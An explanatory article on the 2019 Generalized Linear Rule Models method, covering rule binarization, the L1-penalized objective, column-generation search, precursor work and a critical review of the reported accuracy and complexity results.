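# Generalized Linear Rule Models, the 2019 method of Wei, Dash, Gao and Günlük

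## What is a generalized linear rule model?

A generalized linear rule model predicts a number or a probability by adding up weighted if-then rules. For example, a medical model might raise a patient's risk score if the patient is over 50 and has a blood pressure above 140, lower it if the patient has never smoked, and turn the total into a probability. Dennis Wei, Sanjeeb Dash, Tian Gao and Oktay Günlük of IBM Research introduced the model in *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, a paper at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning.

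The paper addresses an old trade-off between models that are easy to read and models that capture interactions between features. An ordinary linear model gives each feature one weight, so a person can read it term by term, but it misses interactions unless somebody adds the right product terms by hand. Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other (Friedman and Popescu, 2008, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*), as when blood pressure matters only in older patients. Tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, pick up interactions easily. They can also be written as a sum of rules (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*). The list of rules is usually far too long to read, however. Wei and his co-authors wanted to capture interactions with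 only a few short rules.

### Rules and yes/no features

A rule here is one or more yes/no conditions joined by AND. It equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The number of conditions is the rule's degree, so "age > 50" has degree one and "age > 50 AND blood pressure > 140" has degree two.

Most data do not arrive as yes/no answers, and the first step is therefore binarization: turning every category and every numerical threshold into a yes/no feature. A category becomes one indicator per value ("one-hot" coding), plus the negation of each. For a number, Wei and colleagues take the deciles of the training data, the nine values that cut it into ten groups of about equal size, and compare the number with each decile in both directions. Here is an invented patient, a former smoker aged 62 with a blood pressure of 150, with invented deciles:

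| Original feature | Yes/no features | Values for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking: former | = never, = former, = current | 0, 1, 0 |
| | ≠ never, ≠ former, ≠ current | 1, 0, 1 |
| Age: 62 | > 28, > 35, > 41, > 46, > 50, > 55, > 60, > 66, > 74 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| | ≤ the same nine values | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Blood pressure: 150 | > 110, > 116, > 121, > 125, > 129, > 134, > 140, > 147, > 158 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
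| | ≤ the same nine values | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The three features have become 42. This coding loses some precision, since it no longer distinguishes a patient of 61 from one of 65, but a rule can pick out any band between two deciles, such as "age > 50 AND age ≤ 66". Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, an earlier paper by three of the four, mention the other common coding, which cuts the number into intervals and treats each interval as a category, but they preferred thresholds. Here, "over 50" takes one condition with thresholds but would take five with intervals (not in the lowest band, not in the next, and so on).

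Each yes/no feature is either in a rule or out of it, so d features give 2^d − 1 rules, which is about 4.4 trillion for 42 features. Most of these contradict themselves or duplicate other rules. For example, "age > 50 AND age > 35" means the same as "age > 50". The three original features still give 21,174 rules that differ in meaning (55 age ranges × 55 blood pressure ranges × 7 sets of smoking categories, minus the one combination that restricts nothing). Every further numerical feature multiplies the count by 55, so ten numerical features allow about 2.5 × 10^17 distinct rules, too many to list and fit a weight to each. Wei and colleagues avoid listing them all by using column generation, which starts from a few rules and looks for others that would improve the model.

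### From rules to a prediction

Once the rules are there, the rest is a generalized linear model (GLM), the family to which linear and logistic regression belong. The model computes a score, conventionally written η, as a weighted sum of rules:

η = β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …

Each A is a rule with value 0 or 1, each β is its weight, and β₀ is the intercept, which one can think of as the weight of an empty rule that always holds. The prediction is a fixed function of η. Formally, the outcome y follows a distribution of the form

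p(y | x) = h(y) · exp(ηy − Φ(η)),

where Φ, the log-partition function, is the term that makes the probabilities add up to one. The predicted value is the mean of this distribution, and the mean equals the derivative Φ′(η). The paper works out the two most common cases:

- **Logistic regression**, for yes/no outcomes, has Φ(η) = log(1 + e^η). The predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). The loss, meaning the cost of a wrong or unsure prediction during training, is log(1 + e^(−η)) when the true answer is yes and log(1 + e^η) when it is no.
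- **Linear regression**, for numerical outcomes, has Φ(η) = η²/2. The prediction is η itself and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − η)².

Suppose a logistic model for some disease has an intercept of −2.0 and three rules:

- age > 50: +0.6
- age > 50 AND blood pressure > 140: +1.1
- smoking = never: −0.5

The patient in the table meets the first two rules and fails the third, so η = −2.0 + 0.6 + 1.1 = −0.3 and the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 43%. If the patient has the disease, the loss is log(1 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.85; if not, it is about 0.55. If the same patient had a blood pressure of 130, the 1.1 term would drop out and the probability would fall to 20%. A 40-year-old former smoker has a predicted probability of 12% at either blood pressure. The effect of blood pressure therefore depends on the patient's other characteristics, and this interaction appears in a single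 line of the model.

### What training minimizes

Training chooses the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible over n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, ηᵢ) + Σₖ (λ₀ + λ₁dₖ) · |βₖ|

The first part is the average loss. The second is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, and dₖ is the degree of rule k. The parameter λ₀ penalizes weight on any rule, and λ₁ adds a further penalty for every condition in the rule, so a long rule has to reduce the loss by more than a short one to be worth including. Wei and colleagues set λ₁ to a fifth of λ₀ in their experiments. With λ₀ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.002, each unit of weight adds 0.012 to the objective on a first-degree rule and 0.014 on a second-degree one, and the total penalty for the three rules above is about 0.029.

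An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which keeps the model short. Moving a weight away from zero by a small amount ε adds λₖ·ε to the penalty, where λₖ = λ₀ + λ₁dₖ is the rule's own rate, so the weight stays at zero unless the move reduces the loss by more than that. A penalty on squared weights would add only an amount proportional to ε², which is negligible for small ε, and nearly every rule would keep a small nonzero weight.

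The whole objective is also convex, which means that if no small step from a point improves it, no large step will either. It is convex because Φ is convex for every distribution of the form above, η is linear in the weights, absolute values are convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Binarization helps by fixing the thresholds in advance, which leaves the weights as the only unknowns. Choosing which rules to use then becomes a matter of finding which weights are nonzero. Dash and colleagues' 2018 formulation instead used an on/off switch for each rule and a hard cap on total complexity, and the switches made the problem nonconvex. Convexity does not reduce the number of unknowns, since there is still one for every possible rule.

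### First-degree rules only

The paper describes two versions of the model. The simpler one uses only first-degree rules. Each of these rules involves a single original feature, so grouping the terms by feature turns the score into an intercept plus a curve for age, a curve for blood pressure and so on. Statisticians call a sum of one-feature functions a generalized additive model (GAM). GAMs are attractive because a person can see the whole model by plotting each curve.

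The curves here are step functions. If the rules "age > 35", "age > 50" and "age > 66" have weights 0.2, 0.6 and −0.3, the age curve is 0 up to 35, 0.2 up to 50, 0.8 up to 66, and 0.5 beyond. Each weight is the height of one jump, so the L1 penalty applies to jumps, and flat stretches add nothing to it. With interval coding, each weight is the level of the curve within one interval, so an L1 penalty would apply to levels instead. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023), which uses interval coding, adds a separate penalty on the number of steps.

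In this version, Wei and colleagues drop one rule from every complementary pair, for example "age ≤ 50" where "age > 50" is present. The two rules always add up to 1, the value of the empty rule behind the intercept, so raising both weights and lowering the intercept by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Dropping one rule loses nothing, because a weight of w on "age ≤ 50" is the same as w on the intercept and −w on "age > 50". Wei and colleagues think the removal contributes to their sparser models, which seems plausible, though they do not test it separately. Both conditions can still appear in longer rules, where bands need them.

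Rules change a prediction in steps, so if risk rises steadily with age, the model needs many small steps to follow it. Both versions of the model can therefore also include the original numerical features, unbinarized, each with one weight that acts as a slope. The idea comes from Friedman and Popescu, who tested it on 100 simulated datasets. Each had 100 input variables, of which five had a strongly curved joint effect, 30 had linear effects and 65 had none. Rules and linear terms together gave lower errors than either alone. Friedman and Popescu designed the example to favour the combination and say that the gain is often smaller in practice, but they also found that the linear terms seldom do harm, since the L1 penalty can remove them.

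The options give four variants. In the paper's abbreviations, LR1 uses only first-degree rules, LRR uses rules of any degree, and LR1N and LRRN add the numerical features to LR1 and LRR.

### Rules of any degree

The general version does not limit the number of conditions in a rule, so it can include interactions. To capture an interaction among three variables, the model needs at least one rule with conditions on all three. However, a rule with several conditions does not always indicate an interaction. The rule "age > 50 AND age ≤ 66" has degree two but involves only age. Interactions in separate rules can also cancel. For example, "age > 50 AND smoker" and "age > 50 AND non-smoker", with equal weights, add up to an effect of age alone. Identifying an interaction therefore requires looking at the sum of all the model's terms, and Friedman and Popescu warn against inferring one from the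 mere presence of a multi-variable rule.

### Two older ways to build a rule ensemble

Rule ensembles, which are models that add up weighted rules, existed well before 2019. Wei and colleagues changed how the rules get into the model, and they contrast their method with two established approaches.

RuleFit, the 2008 method of Friedman and Popescu, selects rules from a fixed list of candidates. Friedman and Popescu judged a direct search for the best rules generally infeasible beyond a few variables, so they took the candidates from decision trees. RuleFit grows hundreds of small trees on random subsamples of the data. Each node below the root gives one rule, which combines the conditions on the path from the root to that node, so a tree with t end points gives 2(t − 1) rules. In one of their comparisons, 500 trees with six end points each produced 5,000 candidates. A linear fit with an L1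 penalty then sets the weights, typically leaving 80% to 90% of them at zero. The penalty does not account for a rule's length, which depends on the size of the trees. More seriously, the model can never include a good rule that none of the trees contained.

Boosting builds the ensemble one rule at a time. *ENDER* (Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Słowiński, 2010) starts from a constant prediction. In each round, it grows a rule condition by condition, concentrating on the examples that the current model gets most wrong. It then chooses the weight that most reduces the loss and moves on to the next rule "without adjusting those that have already been added". For squared error, that weight is the average remaining error among the examples the rule covers. The weight may no longer be the best choice once later rules cover some of the same examples.

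*Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-point example of how freezing earlier weights can increase error. The targets are −10, −6 and 5. The first rule covers the first two points and gets their average, −8, as its weight. If that weight is frozen, the better of the two remaining rules still leaves a mean squared error of 2.67. If the second rule covers the last two points and both weights are refitted, the first weight shifts to about −10.3 and the error falls to 0.11.

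Wei and colleagues refit the weights every time a new rule enters, so an early rule can lose weight or drop out. Later rule boosting methods by Yang and colleagues and by Behzadimanesh and colleagues also re-optimize all the weights in each round, so the 2019 paper's criticism that boosting leaves earlier rules unrevised applies more to the boosting methods of its time than to these.

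## How does the method search all possible rules, and how new was that?

Column generation is a technique from operations research for solving linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) that have too many variables to write down. Eckstein, Kagawa and Goldberg (2019), in *REPR*, date it to work by Ford and Fulkerson in 1958 and by Gilmore and Gomory in 1961. It gets its name because each variable is a column in the table of constraints. The best solution usually needs only a few of the variables, so one can start with a handful, solve the small problem, and then search for a missing variable that would improve the answer.

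In a generalized linear rule model, the variables are the rule weights. Wei and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fit weights to the current rules. The first round starts with all the first-degree rules, plus the original numerical features in LR1N's counterpart LRRN.
2. Compute the residual of each training example, meaning the prediction minus the true value.
3. Search all rules for the one with the lowest score, as defined below. Do this once for positive weights and once for negative weights.
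4. If the score is below zero, add the rule and go back to step 1, which refits every weight. Otherwise stop.
5. Drop the rules with negligible weight and refit the others without the penalty.

### The score of a rule

A rule outside the model has a weight of zero. The score measures how fast the training objective would change if that weight moved slightly away from zero.

Apart from a term that does not depend on the weights, the loss on one example is Φ(η) − yη. Raising the weight of rule k by a small ε raises η by ε for the examples that the rule covers and does nothing to the others. The loss on a covered example therefore changes at the rate Φ′(η) − y. Since Φ′(η) is the prediction, this rate is simply the residual. The penalty grows at the rule's own rate λₖ, whichever way the weight moves. The two partial derivatives are:

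- for a positive weight: (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢaᵢₖ + λₖ
- for a negative weight: −(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢaᵢₖ + λₖ

Here rᵢ is the residual of example i, and aᵢₖ is 1 if rule k covers it and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts too little for the covered examples, their residuals are negative and a positive weight can reduce the loss. A score below zero means the loss would fall faster than the penalty would rise.

The sum includes only the examples a rule covers, but it is divided by n, the total number of training examples, so a rule that covers very few examples is less likely to be added to the model. In logistic regression no residual is larger than 1 in absolute value, so with λ₀ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.002, a rule with two conditions must cover more than 1.4% of the training data to be added, however wrong the model is about those examples.

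If no rule scores below zero, no small change to the weights improves the objective. Because the objective is convex, the current model is then the best one over all possible rules, including those never listed.

### A worked example

A small example has two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, and four training cases. The target is 4 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The loss is half the squared error, λ₀ is 0.05, λ₁ is 0.01, and the intercept is not penalized. A first-degree rule then has a penalty rate of 0.06, and a second-degree rule has a rate of 0.07.

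The first fit uses only x₁ and x₂. Both get a weight of 1.76, and the intercept is −0.76. With negations allowed, four second-degree rules make sense, and each covers exactly one case:

| Case (x₁, x₂) | Target | First prediction | Residual | Rule covering only this case | Its better score | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.76 | −0.76 | NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ | −0.12 | 0.09 |
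| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | x₁ AND NOT x₂ | −0.18 (negative weight) | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | NOT x₁ AND x₂ | −0.18 (negative weight) | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2.76 | −1.24 | x₁ AND x₂ | −0.24 | 3.72 |

The rule "x₁ AND x₂" has the lowest score, −1.24 / 4 + 0.07 = −0.31 + 0.07 = −0.24, so it enters the model. After refitting, its weight is about 3.63, the intercept is about 0.09, and the weights of both first-degree rules have dropped to zero. The objective, which includes the penalty, falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If the earlier weights were frozen, as in the older boosting methods, the new rule would get a weight of only 0.96 and the objective would fall only to 0.61.

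The new residuals are about 0.09 for the first three cases and −0.28 for the last. The rule x₁ now scores (0.09 − 0.28) / 4 + 0.06, or about 0.01, so the method leaves it out. No other rule scores below zero, which proves that the fit is optimal.

The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero, including the weights of useful rules, which is why the new rule has a weight of 3.63 instead of 4. As a last step, Wei and colleagues therefore keep the rules whose weights exceed 0.00001 in absolute value and refit them without the penalty. In the example, this gives a weight of 4 and an intercept of 0, which matches all four targets exactly. In logistic regression, the refit has no finite solution if the remaining rules separate the two classes perfectly, because larger weights always lower the loss.

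If the search in step 3 is exact, the loop must end, because the number of rules is finite and no rule enters twice. A rule already in the restricted problem never scores below zero after a fit, because the fit has already balanced the rule's effect on the loss against its penalty. This argument depends on the L1 penalty. If the penalty were on squared weights, a rule with weight 4 would have a penalty of 16, while two copies with weight 2 each would have a total penalty of 8, so adding duplicates would keep improving the objective.

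### Finding the best rule exactly

Step 3 is the hard part. Scoring every rule one by one would defeat the purpose, so Wei and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It has one unknown zⱼ for each yes/no feature, equal to 1 if the feature is a condition in the rule, and one unknown aᵢ for each training example, which should equal 1 if the rule covers the example. For positive weights, the program minimizes

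(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢaᵢ + λ₀ + λ₁ Σⱼ zⱼ.

Constraints have to tie the aᵢ to the chosen conditions:

- If rᵢ is positive, then aᵢ plus the number of chosen conditions that example i fails must be at least 1, and aᵢ cannot be negative.
- If rᵢ is negative, then aᵢ + zⱼ can be at most 1 for every condition j that example i fails.

Each example needs only one of the two kinds of constraint, depending on the sign of its residual. If the residual is positive, minimizing pushes aᵢ down, so the program only needs to force aᵢ up to 1 when the example meets every condition. If the residual is negative, minimizing pushes aᵢ up, so the program only needs to hold aᵢ at 0 when some condition fails. In the worked example, case (1, 0) has a positive residual and fails the condition x₂. If the rule includes x₂, aᵢ = 0 satisfies the first constraint, and the case drops out of the sum. For negative weights, the same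 program applies with the signs of the residuals reversed.

For 10,000 patients and the 42 yes/no features of the medical example, the program has 10,042 unknowns instead of one for each of the 4.4 trillion possible rules. It can still be very slow to solve. Without the penalty for rule length, it is a problem that Eckstein and Goldberg showed to be NP-hard in 2012, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

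The integer program comes almost unchanged from the 2018 paper by Dash and colleagues, whose method, Boolean Rule Column Generation (BRCG), learns a short unweighted set of rules for yes/no classification. Both programs have the same unknowns for conditions, the same two kinds of constraint and a penalty for every condition. The main difference is that each training example's contribution to a rule's score comes from the solution of a linear program in BRCG, but is the residual of a regression in the 2019 method.

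With BRCG, Dash and colleagues could complete an exact search on datasets with up to about two thousand examples and a few hundred yes/no features. Once the constraints contained 100,000 or more entries, they could not count on an answer in reasonable time, so they set time limits and switched to a heuristic when the solver found nothing. For the largest datasets, they searched only a random sample of examples and features. The 10,000 patients above would produce roughly 320,000 entries if about half of the residuals are positive.

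### The faster heuristic

The alternative in the 2019 paper builds a rule one condition at a time. It starts from the empty rule, tries every possible first condition and chooses one, then does the same for the second condition, and so on up to a maximum degree. It outputs the best rule found along the way, which is not necessarily the longest.

A condition may be useful only in combination with another, so Wei and colleagues do not choose the next condition by current score alone. They also compute an optimistic bound, which assumes that one further condition, with the usual penalty of λ₁, would exclude every example that counts against the rule and none that counts in its favour. They discard any option whose bound is no better than the score of the best rule found so far, then pick the remaining option with the lowest average of current score and bound.

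In the worked example's search for positive weights, x₁ alone has a current score of 0. It covers one case with residual 1 and one with −1.24. Adding a condition that removed the case with residual 1 would lower the score to −0.24. This is the bound for x₁, and its average with the current score is −0.12. NOT x₁ has a current score of 0.12 and a bound of −0.12, which average to 0. The heuristic therefore continues from x₁ (or from x₂, which ties with it), and adding the other feature gives "x₁ AND x₂".

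Discarding options by their bound is safe, because longer versions of a rule can't beat its bound. But the search can miss better rules because it follows only one option at each length and never goes back. Wei and colleagues tried following several at once and found no benefit. They also tried stopping as soon as any rule scored below zero, which made each round faster but tended to require more rounds because the rules were worse.

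They also keep only the best rule from each search, although adding the best several would take fewer rounds. The top few rules tend to be near-copies, such as "age > 50 AND blood pressure > 140" and "age > 50 AND blood pressure > 134". When several such rules enter together, the L1 penalty does little to favor one over a mixture, because the objective value is almost the same, so the model ends up longer. Dash and colleagues had added every improving rule that their solver returned, but BRCG limits the model's length with a hard cap on total complexity.

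Only an exact search can certify that a model is optimal. The loop stops when the heuristic finds no rule with a negative score, but such a rule may still exist. Wei and colleagues used the heuristic in their main experiments and give only a preliminary result for the integer program. The formulation optimizes over all possible rules, but most of the models they tested are not guaranteed to be optimal over those rules. Even a certificate would cover only the penalized objective on the training data, with the thresholds already fixed, and the final refit changes the weights afterward.

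### Was it the first of its kind?

Wei and colleagues write that they believe theirs is "the first application of CG [column generation] to a nonlinear optimization problem in ML", but they were mistaken. They acknowledge earlier uses of column generation on linear problems in machine learning, including a 2002 boosting method and BRCG, and on nonlinear problems in other fields, such as vehicle routing.

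Shen, Li and Barnes (2010), in *Totally Corrective Boosting for Regularized Risk Minimization*, had already used column generation with an L1 penalty and any convex loss. They list logistic, squared-error and Poisson regression among the losses. Their method adds up "weak classifiers", simple models of any kind, which could include rules. Each round, it looks for the weak classifier with the largest weighted sum of outputs, where each example's weight is the negative derivative of its loss. For these three losses, that weight is the residual, so the search and the stopping test are the same as in the 2019 paper, apart from notation. Shen and colleagues also refit all the classifiers' weights in every round, and their guarantee also requires each search to be exact. They do not provide a way to search through rules.

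Eckstein, Goldberg and Kagawa (2017) published a second precursor, *Rule-Enhanced Penalized Regression by Column Generation using Rectangular Maximum Agreement*, at the same conference two years before the 2019 paper. Their method adds rules to an L1-penalized regression by column generation and finds each rule with an exact search. A rule is a "box" that sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature, such as an age from 51 to 66.

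Whether this counts as a nonlinear problem depends on the loss. With absolute errors, the fitting problem is a linear program; with squared errors, it is a convex quadratic program, which is nonlinear. The fuller 2019 version allows both. Its list of changes since 2017 includes a faster search, a greedy heuristic and a new way to group nearby values, but no change to the loss, so the 2017 version very probably covered squared error too. In any case, the 2010 paper alone refutes the priority claim. Wei and colleagues cite neither group, and nothing suggests that they knew of this work.

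The greedy heuristic of Eckstein and colleagues starts with a box around all the data and at each step narrows the range of one feature, choosing both ends at once. It can therefore add a band such as "age > 50 AND age ≤ 66" in one step. The heuristic of Wei and colleagues needs two steps, and it reaches the second only if the first condition scores well enough on its own.

Kato, Hanada and Takeuchi (2018), in *Learning sparse optimal rule fit by safe screening*, search all rules without column generation. They arrange the rules in a tree where each rule covers only examples that the rule above it also covers. From any rough solution, they can calculate how far its residuals could be from the optimal ones. If the residuals of the examples a rule covers are too small to overcome the penalty, even after allowing for that distance, neither that rule nor any rule below it can be in the best model,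 so they discard the whole branch. One pass through the tree leaves a shortlist that is certain to contain the optimal rules.

On two datasets about the energy efficiency of buildings, each with about 11 billion possible rules, this search took 30 and 32 seconds to produce 100 rules. The published times for Kato and colleagues' 2017 method imply 288 and 222 seconds. The comparison is rough because their code was not public, and their runs used parallel computing and stopped before reaching the optimum.

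Kato and colleagues also compared the optimal rules with those selected by RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's tree-based method. They matched each RuleFit rule with its nearest optimal rule and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was between 0.12 and 0.52 on four regression datasets. Candidate rules from trees can thus be quite different from the best available rules, although the two may still predict about equally well.

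The table shows how the 2019 method differs from its predecessors:

| Work | Loss | How it finds a rule | Higher cost for longer rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Any convex loss | Left open | No |
| Eckstein and colleagues | Absolute or squared error | Exact search or greedy heuristic | No |
| Kato and colleagues | Squared error; squared hinge for classes | One search of a tree | No |
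| Dash and colleagues | Count of classification errors | Integer program, then heuristic | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | Logistic and squared error | Integer program or heuristic | Yes |

Among these methods, only that of Wei and colleagues uses an integer program to find rules for logistic regression, which lets it predict probabilities. It is also the only weighted rule model here that penalizes each condition in a rule. This penalty is a modest step in theory, since Shen and colleagues had already extended their framework to any convex penalty, but it matters for a method meant to produce short rules. The heuristic with its optimistic bound also appears to be new. Overall, the method is a useful new combination of known techniques, but a narrower contribution than the paper's priority claim suggests.

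## How accurate are the models, and how complex?

Wei and colleagues tested their four variants on 16 classification and eight regression datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, credit risk, wine quality and bike rentals. They mainly compared the variants with RuleFit, which selects rules from decision trees and has a version, RuleFitN, that also uses the original numerical features. They also used two less readable methods as benchmarks for accuracy: gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and support vector machines, which here fit smooth curved boundaries or surfaces.

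All scores come from 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. For classification, the main measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every case always gives 0.25. For regression, the main measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains.

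### Measuring complexity

The complexity measure is a weighted count of rules. Each rule counts 1 plus 0.2 for each condition, and an original numerical feature counts 1. The three-rule disease model in the first section has a complexity of 1.2 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 3.8.

The complexity measure counts 1 for each rule plus 0.2 for each condition, so it penalizes long rules only lightly. A rule with five conditions counts as 2.0, less than the 2.4 for two first-degree rules, which have one condition each, though many people would find the two short rules easier to follow. Yang and colleagues count each condition as much as a rule, which would give the long rule 6 and the two short ones 4 in total. A different weight for conditions could change how LRR, which allows rules of any degree, compares with LR1, which allows only first-degree rules.

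### The trade-off curves

Raising λ₀, the main penalty parameter, leaves fewer rules in the model. Wei and colleagues refitted the models over a range of λ₀ values and plotted error against complexity. On most classification datasets, RuleFit's curve is worse than those of the new models. On the MAGIC telescope data, RuleFit eventually reaches a lower Brier score but does worse at low complexity. Many of the curves improve steeply at first and then flatten, so Wei and colleagues suggest that models with a few tens of rules may perform nearly as well as the best.

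The regression results are more mixed. RuleFit's curves stay below those of LRR and LRRN on four of the eight datasets and cross them on two more. On the bike data, RuleFit reaches a much higher R².

Longer rules help most on large datasets and where features interact strongly. On musk, a dataset of molecules, LRR gets a Brier score of 0.014 when tuned for performance, against 0.025 for LR1, but its complexity is 1,256, against 263. On the small Pima diabetes dataset, LRR has a worse trade-off between accuracy and complexity than LR1, probably because it overfits to chance patterns in the training data. On the FICO credit data, LRR beats LR1, but the advantage disappears once both can use the original numerical features.

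In the preliminary run on the MAGIC data, the exact search improved on the greedy heuristic in some cases. This is too little evidence to tell how much accuracy the heuristic usually loses.

### Models tuned for performance

In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues chose λ₀ for the best predictions, using further cross-validation within the training data. They then ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, with 1 as the best:

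| Method | Brier score | Complexity (classification) | R² | Complexity (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 5.81 | 2.31 | 6.75 | 2.31 |
| LRR | 4.12 | 3.19 | 4.88 | 3.75 |
| LR1N | 4.75 | 2.56 | 5.00 | 1.94 |
| LRRN | 3.56 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| RuleFit | 4.84 | 4.66 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| RuleFitN | 3.59 | 5.34 | 3.50 | 4.88 |
| Boosted trees | 5.31 | – | 3.38 | – |
| Support vector machine | 4.00 | – | 5.00 | – |

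LRRN and RuleFitN are practically tied on the Brier score. A Friedman test across all eight methods, which checks whether their mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain, gives p = 0.082, only weak evidence that the methods differ. In follow-up comparisons with LRRN, only LR1 is significantly worse, and only at the 0.10 level. For accuracy, the share of correct yes/no answers, the overall test gives p = 0.202.

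The difference in complexity is much clearer. RuleFit's classifiers are on average three to four times as complex as the new ones, and both RuleFit versions are significantly more complex than LRRN at the 0.05 level. LRRN's models have a median complexity of about 57, but their complexity reaches 1,145 on the gas dataset and 1,348 on musk.

The FICO data, from a 2018 challenge on explainable credit models, are a good example of the general pattern:

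| Method | Brier score | Weighted number of rules | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0.179 | 92.6 | 73.8% |
| LRR | 0.179 | 72.9 | 73.8% |
| LR1N | 0.178 | 81.0 | 74.0% |
| LRRN | 0.178 | 51.8 | 73.9% |
| RuleFit | 0.180 | 239.8 | 73.8% |
| RuleFitN | 0.179 | 183.4 | 74.0% |
| Boosted trees | 0.180 | – | 73.3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.188 | – | 72.4% |

The last column comes from a separate run tuned for correct answers, and the complexities correspond to the Brier scores. All methods except the support vector machine have Brier scores between 0.178 and 0.180, with standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002, so their accuracy is practically the same. LRRN has a complexity of 51.8, or roughly 40 terms, which is less than a third of RuleFitN's complexity. LR1N has the same Brier score as LRRN without any interactions, so the longer rules make the model shorter here but no more accurate.

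In regression, LRRN has the best mean rank. The overall test gives p = 0.046, but again LRRN is significantly better only than LR1. Ranks also don't reflect the size of the differences. LRRN and RuleFitN each have the higher R² on four of the eight datasets, but LRRN loses by more. On the bike data, it reaches an R² of 68.9%, against 83.0% for both versions of RuleFit and 83.9% for boosted trees. Averaged over the eight datasets, R² is 55.3% for LRRN and 57.3% for RuleFitN. LRRN's models are less complex than RuleFitN's on six of the eight, but the difference in mean complexity rank is not significant.

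Wei and colleagues propose refining the thresholds during training, which they expect to help with regression in particular. But the thresholds cannot explain the gap on the bike data, because RuleFit without numerical features used the same decile thresholds. Every rule it found was also available to LRR, which scored only 69.1%. The cause is more likely the greedy search or the limits that Wei and colleagues set on rounds and computing time.

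### Problems with the comparison

Some test conditions favored particular methods. Boosted trees normally choose their own thresholds, but they received the numerical features already cut at deciles, which may have handicapped them. The support vector machines and RuleFitN received the original values. For the trade-off curves, Wei and colleagues chose RuleFit's tree size using the test results, which they acknowledge gives RuleFit a slight advantage.

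Some of RuleFit's classification results look wrong. On ILPD, a dataset of Indian liver patients, both versions have a Brier score of 0.250 with no rules, as if they predicted 50% for everyone. About 71.5% of the patients belong to the larger class, so predicting that base rate would score 0.715 × 0.285 ≈ 0.204. On bank-mkt, which covers a bank's marketing calls, RuleFit scores 0.173 with no rules, while predicting the base rate would score 0.100. A constant prediction of about 38% would produce the 0.173, although only 11% of cases belong to the smaller class.

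The software may have applied the L1 penalty to the intercept as well as to the rules. In that case, a strong penalty would pull the predictions of a model without rules towards 50%, and RuleFit's scores would also be too high at the low-complexity end of the other classification curves, where the new models have their most consistent advantage. Wei and colleagues also refit their own column-generation models without the penalty, but do not mention doing the same for RuleFit.

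RuleFit's results for Pima and for transfusion, a dataset of blood donors, are identical in all four classification tables, down to the standard errors. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the same duplicates appear in the conference proceedings. The numbers are plausible for either dataset, so it is unclear which row is wrong.

These problems matter most for the published tie in accuracy, which depends a lot on four doubtful rows. On the 12 classification datasets without such entries, RuleFitN has a better Brier score than LRRN on nine and a worse one on three, though its advantage on two of the nine, banknote and mushroom, is negligible. Ranks recalculated from the printed scores for these 12 datasets average 2.75 for RuleFitN and 4.08 for LRRN, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out the datasets where RuleFit failed favors it, especially if users of the same software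 would run into the same failures.

With the failed runs excluded, LRRN's classifiers are still less complex than RuleFitN's on all 12 remaining datasets. The failed runs had made RuleFit look simpler than it is, because they counted as models with almost no rules. They do not affect the regression results.

### Later comparisons

Two papers from 2026 test generalized linear rule models (GLRMs) directly. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, compare them with several other methods on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. Their classification measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The table also includes explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which use boosted trees to learn one curve per feature and had no interactions in this test, and XGBoost, a standard version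 of boosted trees:

| Dataset | GLRM | RuleFit | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes (AUROC) | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer (AUROC) | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease (AUROC) | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| German credit (AUROC) | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Adult income (AUROC) | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing (AUROC) | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
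| Ames housing (R²) | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| California housing (R²) | 0.756 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| Wine quality (R²) | 0.410 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.458 |

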